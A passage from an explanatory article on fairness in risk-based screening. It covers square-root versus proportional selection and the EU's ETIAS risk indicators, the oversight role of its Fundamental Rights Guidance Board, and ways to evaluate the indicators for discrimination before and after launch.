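The method needs numerical estimates of each person's risk, which Scientific American's *Face Value* calls "a tall order". But errors in those estimates do less damage under the square-root method than under proportional selection. If the 100 people in the example were no riskier than anyone else, the square-root method would need about 10,800 checks, 8% more than giving everyone an equal chance of selection. Proportional selection would need about 19,700.

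Searching people in proportion to the square root of their estimated risk reduces unequal treatment but does not remove it. An innocent member of the high-risk group would still face ten times as many checks as other people. If the risk estimate relied on ethnicity, using it to select people would still be direct discrimination. The result is most useful for answering the claim that security requires searches in proportion to estimated risk, because even with perfect estimates, an agency can make a long search more efficient by concentrating less on the people it suspects most.

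### Evaluations before and after use: ETIAS

ETIAS will combine several of these safeguards with its ban on sensitive data. Article 33 of the ETIAS regulation requires the risk indicators to be targeted and proportionate. The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, must assess the indicators before use and evaluate them afterwards. The European Commission must review the specific risks behind them at least every six months.

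The article also specifies sources of evidence, some better than others. One is data on overstaying, which officials can get from the EU's Entry/Exit System, a register of border crossings by non-EU travellers. The register should cover everyone who enters, not only the people officers suspect, so it avoids much of the bias in search records. However, an unrecorded exit could look like an overstay. Another is the rate at which border officers refuse entry to members of a group, which also depends on whom they question.

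Refusals of ETIAS applications are riskier evidence because they could create a feedback loop. If the software flags people in one occupation, officials will examine more of their applications and may find more reasons to refuse them. That occupation's refusal rate will then look "abnormal" in the statistics, which could justify keeping the indicator. Comparing these refusals with the results for applications examined at random would show whether applications from that occupation really had more grounds for refusal.

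#### The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board

The regulation also set up a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board. According to Frontex, its members represent Frontex's fundamental rights officer and consultative forum, the EU's two data protection bodies and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The board can therefore draw on expertise from outside the unit that writes the indicators.

The board has worked on discrimination for several years. Riehle's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available* (2024) reports that in 2023 FRA presented a project on the risk of discrimination in the screening algorithm. In 2024 the board issued *Guidance note 1* (Frontex), subtitled "The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules". In June 2025 it discussed the criteria for assessing indicators before use, according to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance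 Board meets*. A second guidance note, on applicants' right to an effective judicial remedy, followed in late 2025, according to Riehle's *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*.

FRA reported that on 14 and 15 April 2026 the board discussed evaluations of the screening rules before and after use. The announcement gives no criteria or results, and Article 33 sets no maximum gap between groups. ETIAS is not yet in operation, so there is no evidence of how the rules affect real applicants.

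The board's influence may also be limited. It advises the ETIAS Screening Board, which consists of representatives of national units, Frontex and Europol and is itself only advisory. The Central Unit defines the indicators, assesses them and decides whether to delete them, so it evaluates its own work. The Frontex Consultative Forum on Fundamental Rights' *Twelfth Annual Report 2024* (2025) says the forum usually hears little about how far Frontex has taken its advice into account, though this complaint is about its advice in general. A duty to publish the Guidance Board's recommendations and explain any refusal to follow them would make it easier to see whether the board changed anything.

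#### What the evaluations could measure

Before ETIAS uses an indicator, the Central Unit could run it on real applications without acting on the matches. This test would show how often the indicator, alone and together with the other indicators, selected applicants of each nationality, sex and age group. It would not show selection rates by ethnicity or religion, because the application form does not record them.

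After launch, data on overstaying would allow an unusually good test of the indicators, because officials will presumably authorise many of the applicants who match one. Suppose 10,000 applicants match an indicator and officials authorise 9,500 of them. If 2% of those who travel overstay, compared with 1.9% of travellers who did not match, the indicator probably contributes little. Evaluators could repeat the comparison for each nationality to see whether the indicator predicts overstaying for some and only delays others.

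Nobody can observe whether the 500 people whom officials refused would have overstayed. If officials refused the people most likely to overstay, the 2% understates how well the indicator works. The Central Unit could reduce this uncertainty by authorising a random sample of borderline applicants, though this might admit a few more people who overstay. It could not reasonably do the same for applicants who may pose a serious security threat. For security indicators, evaluators would have to rely mainly on the quality of the intelligence and on how evenly the matches are spread across groups.
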